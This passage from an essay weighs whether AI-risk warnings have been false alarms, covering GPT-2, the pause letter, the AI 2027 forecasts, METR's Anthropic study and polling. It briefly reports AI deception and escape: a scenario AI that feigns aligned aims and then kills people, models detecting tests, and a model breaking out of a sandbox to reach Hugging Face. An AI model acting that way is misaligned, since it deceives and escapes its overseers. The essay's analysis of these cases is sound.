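The incentives differ too. Brown and Campbell expected most American firms to cope with Y2K because a firm that neglected its computers would lose its own money. An AI company that delays a release to make it safer pays for the delay, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. If nothing then goes wrong, its shareholders may reasonably ask what the delay was for, and the company may have no evidence like the misdated Medicare claims to show them.

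## How warnings about AI come to be counted as failures

Unlike the Y2K warnings, most warnings about AI have no agreed date by which they should come true, yet people already speak of them as failures. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world had not ended. On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world.

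Soon afterwards, a writer who shares the worry about AI looked for evidence of both claims. Some Victorian doctors had feared that jolting trains drove passengers mad, but the writer found nobody who had expected trains or electricity to end human life. The nearest match was a fear about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that a man in Hawaii sued to stop in 2008 because he thought it would create a black hole. Physicists reassured the public about the collider, whereas some of the most cited AI researchers are raising the alarm about AI.

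The writer then looked at five published versions of the complaint that AI safety advocates had cried wolf. None cited a failed prediction of catastrophe. An open request on Twitter for a specific prediction of catastrophe that had since proved false also produced none. People instead complained about overly strict proposals, OpenAI's handling of an early model, and people who predict doom but will not say when.

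This was a weak test because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them already agreed with the writer, and it could have missed a claim that someone had quietly deleted. One reply alleged that the protest group Stop AI had once said on its website that every AI model above a fairly small size risked causing human extinction, and had later removed the statement. The writer could not confirm the story but found it believable, and thought it the clearest case of crying wolf in the replies.

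The standard was also so strict that it did not count misleading warnings as failures if they made no prediction. One researcher complained that a popular account had made his team's laboratory experiment sound as if they had caught a model trying to escape in the real world. Another reader thought the account had summarised the experiment fairly. The writer did accept that it will be fair to say the AI safety community cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, or by about 2035.

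### Precautions and proposals scored as predictions

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in passable prose, and held back the largest version. It said that people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It then released larger versions in stages while watching for misuse, and released the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

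OpenAI warned about spam and fake news when it delayed the full release of GPT-2 by nine months, but people now remember the model as "too dangerous to release" and cite it as an early false alarm about the end of the world. Delaying one research model for nine months does little harm, so even a small chance of widespread misuse could justify it. The lack of obvious misuse before the full release in November is poor evidence that the full model was harmless, because the public did not have it yet. Still, no great wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed the full release either, so OpenAI probably did overestimate the danger.

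Critics now also treat the pause letter of March 2023 as a failed prophecy, though it gave no date for a catastrophe. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The companies did not pause, and no catastrophe followed. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, first describes the alarm of 2023 in a way that readers would take for the present day, then calls the alarm of 2026 the "latest" panic.

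Many people who signed the letter calling for a six-month pause expected neither the pause nor an apocalypse. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course paper, and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the 37 had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. They wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to slow down. The sample is small and leaned towards people at MIT, but it shows that a signature on the letter cannot be taken as a prediction of catastrophe.

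Proposals to regulate models above a certain size are easier to mistake for predictions, because they contain a number. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations, or operations, it takes. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations as able to threaten human existence if seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers did not intend. It called for outside audits and tight security for these models, and for developers to pause or withdraw any that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had released Llama 2, which was above the lower limit, before the report came out. Even the sympathetic writer who had searched for failed predictions called that limit a mistake.

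The usual defence that a proposal is not a prediction is only partly true, as the cost-loss ratio shows. Suppose an audit costs $5 million and would prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. The audit is worth doing if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 10,000, so a person can ask for it while thinking disaster very unlikely. Withdrawing a $5 billion product to prevent the same disaster is worth it only if the chance is above 1 in 10. A person who demands the withdrawal has in effect forecast a chance that high, and critics can fairly hold the forecast against them if model after model turns out to be harmless. This reasoning fails when the loss is human extinction, because almost any precaution then seems worth taking at almost any probability.

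### Odds heard as certainties

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

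Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI's aims in line with what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at ">10%" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Two days after the resignation, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) responded with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Cooper, a CNN presenter, had interviewed Coxon. In the full headline, Marcus said this would not happen by 2030. But Coxon had said only that it "could", and Hubinger's estimate gave humanity almost a 90 percent chance of surviving to 2036. If people are still here in 2031, Marcus's prediction will have been correct, but that will not show that Hubinger's estimate was wrong.

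In the body of the piece, Marcus did disagree with them on substance. He wrote that nobody on the worried side had explained, with any sophistication, how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He also doubted that AI researchers knew much about war, or about how the world works outside their technical field. These are reasons to put the chance far below 10 percent, and people can debate them now instead of waiting for 2030.

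The political scientist John Mueller had the opposite complaint, that alarmists who give odds cannot be proved wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) expects that if humanity is still here in ten years, few people will notice, and those who gave the warning will be free to announce that they were "90 percent right".

He is correct that survival would count for very little. Suppose an audience trusts two estimates equally, Hubinger's, taken as exactly 10 percent, and a sceptic's, of 0.1 percent. After ten years without extinction, its trust in Hubinger should fall only from 50 to about 47 percent. The wording "more than 10 percent" makes the forecast even harder to score, because nobody can tell how far trust should fall without knowing what number he meant. If he meant 50 percent, the same ten years should lower trust in him to 33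 percent.

Hubinger did not say how he had arrived at the figure. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) complained that no one seemed curious about this, and that Hubinger seemed to have plucked the number out of thin air. In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball reported that Geoffrey Hinton had told the BBC the estimate was "not unreasonable", but that comment does not explain how Hubinger reached it. A critic could better test Hubinger's judgement by asking him for forecasts of nearer events, on which he and Mueller would also disagree.

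Mueller's history is less convincing than his point about odds. He lists earlier alarms that did not come true, such as the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Morgenthau claimed near certainty, unlike Hubinger, and Mueller notes this difference when he calls the AI alarmists "more cagey". Mueller also agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint kept the nuclear peace, some of the old warnings may have helped to prevent the disaster they described. Mueller does not try to separate those warnings from the ones that were wrong.

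### One record for everybody, and claims without a date

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) answered Coxon and Hubinger by citing the industry's past predictions. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. Mark Zuckerberg promised that people would soon work and shop in the metaverse, a shared virtual world. Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten years.

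None of the items on the list was a warning, and neither Coxon nor Hubinger made any of them. The list is somewhat relevant to AI because it suggests that people in technology expect things to arrive sooner than they do, and a warning that dangerous AI is near depends on the technology arriving soon. But the list is not evidence that the technology would be safe once it arrived, and Jones calls the risk that AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure serious.

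Even the people who signed the same letter held very different views. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Struckman and Kupiec that he disagreed with almost every line of it. Other signatories were mainly worried about misinformation, jobs or the concentration of power. An audience that lumps them all together as "doomers" will count each one's mistakes against the rest. But these people have little in common except the subject, unlike forecasters who all extend the same trend line.

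People who warn about AI without naming a year get a different complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, but he has repeatedly declined to say when it will arrive. Critics call his claim unfalsifiable, and they are right about its timing because, unlike the scenario AI 2027, he has given no year against which to check it.

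People can still check some of what such a theory implies about weaker systems. People in AI safety have long worried that a capable model would recognise when its makers were testing it, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios this had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact" of working with the models. That counts in favour of the people who worried about it, but it is far from evidence that AI will cause human extinction.

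The evidence can also be ambiguous. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model that was supposed to be in a sealed test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many reports said the model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She saw the incident as a case of poor security. Yudkowsky's side could answer that developers will keep making such mistakes with more capable models, so both sides can cite the incident as evidence.

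### The elections of 2024

Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected fake videos and voices made with AI to deceive voters on a new scale. This forecast had a date, and researchers counted what happened. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of experts that ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and it pointed to the elections due in India, the United States, Britain and elsewhere. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

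The predicted flood of AI disinformation did not come in the 2024 elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that Wired magazine had collected, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They judged that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for example by editing a video or hiring an impersonator. The Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in Britain's general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election and political misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

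These counts miss what people sent one another privately, and a video that few people saw could still have mattered in a close local contest. But three groups using different methods all found far less than the forecasts had led people to expect.

As a forecast about 2024, the warning was mostly a false alarm, and companies' precautions do not seem to explain why. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the election. But anyone could also download free image and voice tools that had no such restrictions, and those tools did not produce a flood either. Similarly, the small businesses that ignored Y2K had little trouble.

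The failed prediction, however, concerned only 2024 and the tools available that year. AI video improved greatly in 2025 and 2026, so the counts are weak evidence about elections held since, which would need new counts. The failure is also little basis for judging Yudkowsky or Hubinger, since a person can expect superintelligence to be lethal without having any view on whether voters in 2024 would fall for a fake video.

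### Whether the warnings are advertising

Critics who think companies profit from alarm can dismiss a warning without waiting for its date to pass. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applied the term to Coxon and Hubinger. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI bring in press coverage and impress investors. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Serazio thought companies valued so highly had to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could kill everyone.

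Few of these critics think that Coxon or Hubinger was lying. Jacobin and Ball both accept that the two believe what they say, and Serazio writes that the alarm is part of selling AI whether or not anyone intends it. This charge is milder than the one against the boy in the fable, who lied, but it is harder to answer because a sincere person can still be biased. AI companies presumably attract people who already think AI will be immensely powerful, and such people may overestimate both its benefits and its harms. That is a good reason to lower Hubinger's 10 percent estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate a sales pitch.

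Coxon's finances give the charge little support. He told Mills that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI of the same recklessness. Someone inventing a scandal would probably have claimed to have seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Coxon said he had not seen this, but feared that the pressure to race would make it happen.

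The same modesty weakens his warning in another way. Coxon was passing on his colleagues' fears and his own expectations about competition, and most of the evidence he mentioned was already public. When CNN asked him how AI might lead to extinction, he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face. Ball thought anybody could have made up that answer without working at an AI company. Marcus defended Coxon against what he called lies about Coxon's career. He considered Coxon a good witness to what people at the two companies believe, but a much weaker one on whether they are right.

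Hubinger, who stayed, is a harder case for both sides. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. That would be a strange thing for a company to advertise just before a share sale, and within a day Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. But Anthropic does not seem to have been embarrassed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a programmer's blog, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree", and notes that Amodei published a plan to keep building.

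AI companies are unusual in warning about a technology they sell themselves. Companies have usually tried to frighten customers about somebody else's product. In the 1880s, for example, Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned against his rival George Westinghouse's alternating current as a deadly danger. But Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible AI company, so warning that AI is dangerous in careless hands can similarly help it against its rivals. Jacobin makes the related point that the danger becomes the justification for building AI, since somebody worse would otherwise build it first.

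Critics mostly assume that alarm brings in money. Marcus writes that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time somebody screams that AI will kill us all. Investors did put in billions during those years, but they were also watching the models improve and the number of customers grow, and nobody in this dispute has separated the effect of the warnings from the effect of that progress. 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a disagreement about this among editors at the technology site TechCrunch. Kirsten Korosec thought that investors might read danger as a sign of technical leadership and value a company more highly for it. Sean O'Kane said that the summer's incidents did not look like packaged publicity, and that they gave the impression that some companies had not fully mastered their own models.

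Serazio concedes that a warning can be an advertisement and still be true. A locksmith who warns about burglaries helps his own business, but his customers can look up the burglary figures. No such figures exist for human extinction, so the audience judges the speaker's motives, whereas for some other dangers it can look at the evidence.

### A warning that outsiders could check

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because, it said, the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. A company calling its own product too dangerous to release looks like a clear case of criti-hype, and it resembles OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2.

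But the claim was about a model that already existed. In June, Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it could not tell how much the model had improved in practice at finding them. So Anthropic was right about an important part of its warning, whatever the announcement did for its sales, and may have overstated the rest.

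On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anyone who counts GPT-2 as a false alarm because OpenAI eventually released it could count Mythos as one too, after only two months. That would ignore the safeguards and the purpose of the delay, which was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Judging whether the delay worked would require knowing which flaws the selected organisations fixed in those weeks and whether attackers would otherwise have found them first.

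## The AI 2027 scenario and its changing dates

The best-known dated warning about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and two other colleagues. It tells a month-by-month story of how AI might go from clumsy assistants to superintelligence in under three years. Unlike Anthropic's warning about Mythos, it concerned systems that nobody had yet built.

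In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that is good at AI research, and uses each model to build the next one faster. AI takes over the company's coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and an AI that had only pretended to share its makers' aims kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control of AI.

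A story this detailed is unlikely to come true in every particular, as Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He put the chance that AI would end up with the kind of goals it has in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and added that "anything you say individually will be unlikely". The actual forecasts are in the scenario's appendices.

### How 2027 could be the likeliest year and still be unlikely

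The 2027 in the title was the single year the authors thought most likely, and their median forecasts were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gives Kokotajlo's April 2025 median for AGI as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. By AGI they meant what they now call top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

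Two people can agree on the likeliest year and still have medians three years apart. Here is an invented example.

| Chance that AGI arrives in | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 25% | 20% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 20% |
| Second forecaster | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 47% |

Both forecasters would name 2027 as the most likely year. The first forecaster's cumulative probability passes 50 percent in 2028, but the second's does not do so until 2031, because she assigns almost half of the probability to later dates.

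Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the title *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility its authors would miss once 2027 came. They defended the title by saying it attracted attention, and it did. I don't think either side was wrong about the facts.

A title with a year in it reaches people who would never look at a table of probabilities, and they will remember only the year. In the earlier calculation, an audience that hears a 30 percent chance as 95 percent loses nearly all its trust after one failed prediction. AI 2027 stresses its uncertainty several times, including in a paragraph later added to the foreword, but people who have seen only the title will not have read those caveats.

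### The model behind the story

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 forecasting model. One version of the model relied on the "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had found that this length was doubling at a fairly steady rate. The model gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would take about 10 percent less time than the one before.

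titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 percent less, all the doublings there could ever be fit into 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. Starting in April 2025, AI would be able to do tasks of unlimited length by June 2029. An AI a thousand times weaker at the start would get there on the same day, provided its first doubling also took five months, so on this curve the date says very little about how capable AI is now. The authors had a reason for the assumption, since an AI that can do anything a person can do has no longest task. But that is an argument for some upward bend in the curve, and it does not settle how sharp the bend should be or when it should start.

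Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and the team corrected the model. A graph they had shared also contained an error. The corrections were one reason he moved his median estimate for the arrival of AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July. He had never fully trusted the model. Its two versions predicted a "superhuman coder" in 2027 and 2028, while his own median was 2030. He chose a later date to allow for mistakes that nobody had found yet.

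### A delay that newspapers made longer

Kokotajlo's median also moved later during 2025, to the end of 2029 in August and to "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" in November. The group released a new forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was December 2030, and Lifland's was January 2035.

The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc. wrote that an expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. Kokotajlo had not predicted that humanity would end in 2027, and even in the scenario's worse ending, people survive until 2030.

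The AI Futures Project listed three kinds of error in this coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode (the most likely year) with a new median, or with the new model's central output, and treated the whole difference as a change of mind. Several also attributed to Kokotajlo the default dates on the model's website, which came from Lifland's assumptions.

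These mistakes all made the revision look bigger. Kokotajlo had moved his own AGI median by about two and a half years and Lifland by about three and a half, but a reader who compared the 2027 in the title with Lifland's new median would see a delay of at least seven years. The authors admitted that they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently, so a reporter could easily have made these mistakes.

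The record gives some support to the complaint that the predicted date always recedes. In December 2022 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, between four and five years away. In January 2026, three years later, it was still nearly five years away. But neither he nor Lifland has always predicted AGI in about five years. Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts had moved closer, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and about 2030 by the end of that year. Lifland's median was 2060 as recently as 2021.

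### Marking the scenario against 2025

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and judged most of the others to be on schedule.

OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The best score on a test of fixing real software faults was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85 percent. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its competitors, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

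Because the predictions covered such different things, their average depends heavily on how they are weighted. Counting every prediction equally gave 75 percent, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. Time horizons were growing at 104 percent of the pace predicted by a corrected version of the original model, but at only 66 percent of the pace shown in the faulty graph. The estimate that matters most to the plot, how much AI was speeding up AI research, did badly. By the end of 2025, the speedup was roughly what the authors had originally thought it was at the start of the story, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point.

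The scenario's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, fills 2027, starting 21 months after publication and ending after 33. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those figures become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Readers who had taken the scenario as a forecast of 2027 could fairly call it too fast at that point, though it was still much closer than a forecast that expected little to change.

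In August the authors raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, and used 75 percent as their working figure. Some of that rise may have come from dropping the older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that had fallen short. The authors also recorded new misses. In the scenario, China has merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this happening. Their largest error was about how much AI would preoccupy the public.

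### The dates come back

The group's forecast timelines got shorter through 2026, but its announcements kept changing which milestone they referred to. An **Automated Coder** is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A **superhuman AI researcher** is a harder milestone, at which the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. **TED-AI** is harder still because it covers nearly all mental work.

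| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI (median) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI (median) | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI (median) | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder (median) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (median) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder (median, if nothing slows development) | November 2027 | January 2030 |
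| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (if nobody deliberately slows development) | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mostly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, he had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Unlike the faster doubling, which was a matter of measurement, the lower requirement was a judgement that another forecaster might not share.

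By August the authors had come to think that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a way of predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive, partly because people disagree so much about how sharply the curve bends. titotal had made a similar complaint a year before. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on company revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

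The simplest version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, as the top of the range in one METR study suggested, the forecast moves to about May 2029. If the gain doubled every ten months, it moves to early 2030. Doubts about how useful AI is today therefore affect this forecast less than doubts about how fast its usefulness is growing.

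The August update also changed what the forecasts meant. Previously, some authors had allowed for the chance that governments would slow AI down, while others had not. They now agreed to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as was technically feasible. This makes their views on the technology clearer, but if there were a serious slowdown, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been right.

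On 10 November 2026 the group published a much larger revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030, so his forecast had moved more than two years earlier in under three months.

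### What METR found at Anthropic

The authors said their biggest single reason was METR's report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

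The main measurement was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

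METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives roughly the 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI that Lifland and colleagues used. They judged that speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive.

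The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI's share is still 80 percent, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason if one fears a race, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion. METR also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

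Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and saw only the public version, thought the finding was bigger than it sounds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that better methods are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training, so methods might have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the rate at which methods improve takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After allowing for easy ideas running out, Cotra estimated that researchers would have to be working about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff had informally reported working about twelve times as fast.

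### What the sceptics replied

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, and then changed his mind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Cotra's kind of reasoning in reverse. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, he calculated, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of them than give up its best models, and he doubted its researchers would agree. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's staff rather than go back from the newest models to GPT-5.2, an older one. Tadepalli calculated that this implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

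The OpenAI answers are about a different company, and they measure the gain over an older AI model rather than over working without AI. They are still a good reason to distrust the twelvefold figure, which came from informal polls that staff answered with emoji.

Tadepalli's other explanation, which METR had not ruled out, was that researchers had more computing power for experiments. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated that allowing for this cut AI's share of the acceleration to below half. On METR's central figure, the speed-up due to AI would then be under 1.45. The two causes are hard to separate, since by his account Anthropic bought the extra computers partly because AI had made its researchers faster. But the difference matters for a forecast, because a company has to keep paying for more computers, whereas better AI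 might go on improving itself.

He also pointed out that the study covered only AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate that work but doubt that it will then quickly master everything else, because data from other fields takes time to collect. METR's evidence has no bearing on that disagreement, so it supports the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher much better than it supports the 35 to 65 percent for TED-AI.

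In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. An estimate based on test scores implied that the best AI in September could complete tasks that take a person nearly 27 hours, with an 80% success rate. The companies' own data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The original scenario was even further off than the test-based estimate, with time horizons more than 100 times those the companies measured for comparable models. Naam had hardly any data from Anthropic, because it had not published the same detail, and he called its redactions irresponsible. His comparison is strong evidence that test scores exaggerate how much messy work AI can do alone, which is a problem for anyone who extends those scores into 2027. It does not refute METR's finding that progress has sped up.

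People who share the concerns raised in AI 2027 also disagreed about how far to move the dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thought some people were overreacting, while others were only now making changes they should have made months before. He warned against any plan that works only if the crucial events come in 2027, or only if they don't.

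He also collected other forecasts that had shortened since the report. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Many of these forecasts rely on METR's study, so they are not independent of one another.

### A verdict before the date

When the January headlines appeared, the end of 2027 was almost two years away and the scenario's main predictions were not yet due. The following month, the authors wrote that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. Newspapers had reported a change in the authors' published opinion as though the event had failed to happen. Experiments have tested how audiences judge people who change a forecast, but in this case the headlines are enough to show that candour harmed the forecasters, because reporters would have had nothing to write about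 if they had kept quiet about their doubts.

In the April 2025 forecast, 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, with a chance well below 50 percent. By November 2026 the forecast had returned to 2027, and the authors thought a superhuman AI researcher was more likely than not to arrive that year. A failed forecast would therefore now damage their credibility more. Suppose an audience trusts them and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic gives the event a 2 percent chance. If they had said 25 percent and 2027 passed without the event, trust in them should fall from 50 to 43 percent. If they had said 60 percent, it should fall to 29 percent.

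The changing forecasts give critics grounds to complain of overconfidence rather than of crying wolf. The 2025 model predicted progress that was too fast, by its authors' own account. The 2026 model then gave a less than 4 percent chance to a speed-up that, on their reading of METR, happened within three months. One would expect errors in both directions from people whose models understate uncertainty, not from people who always exaggerate the danger. In November the authors could not say with any confidence why the latest model had been wrong.

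None of this confirms the scenario. The forecast has returned to 2027 but has yet to be tested, and METR measured faster progress at one company, not a loss of control. The November forecast assumes that nobody slows AI development. If nobody does and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast will have failed. If companies or governments do slow development, as its authors urge, the forecast can't be scored. If such an AI arrives on time, the date will have been right, but the warning that it could escape human control will remain unresolved.

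## Whether failed warnings have cost AI safety its audience

The best series of comparable polls shows no sign that Americans have become less worried about AI as the years have passed without a catastrophe. Their worry should have fallen if the alarm of 2023 had worn out their patience. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives results from the six times since 2021 that US adults were asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

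| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
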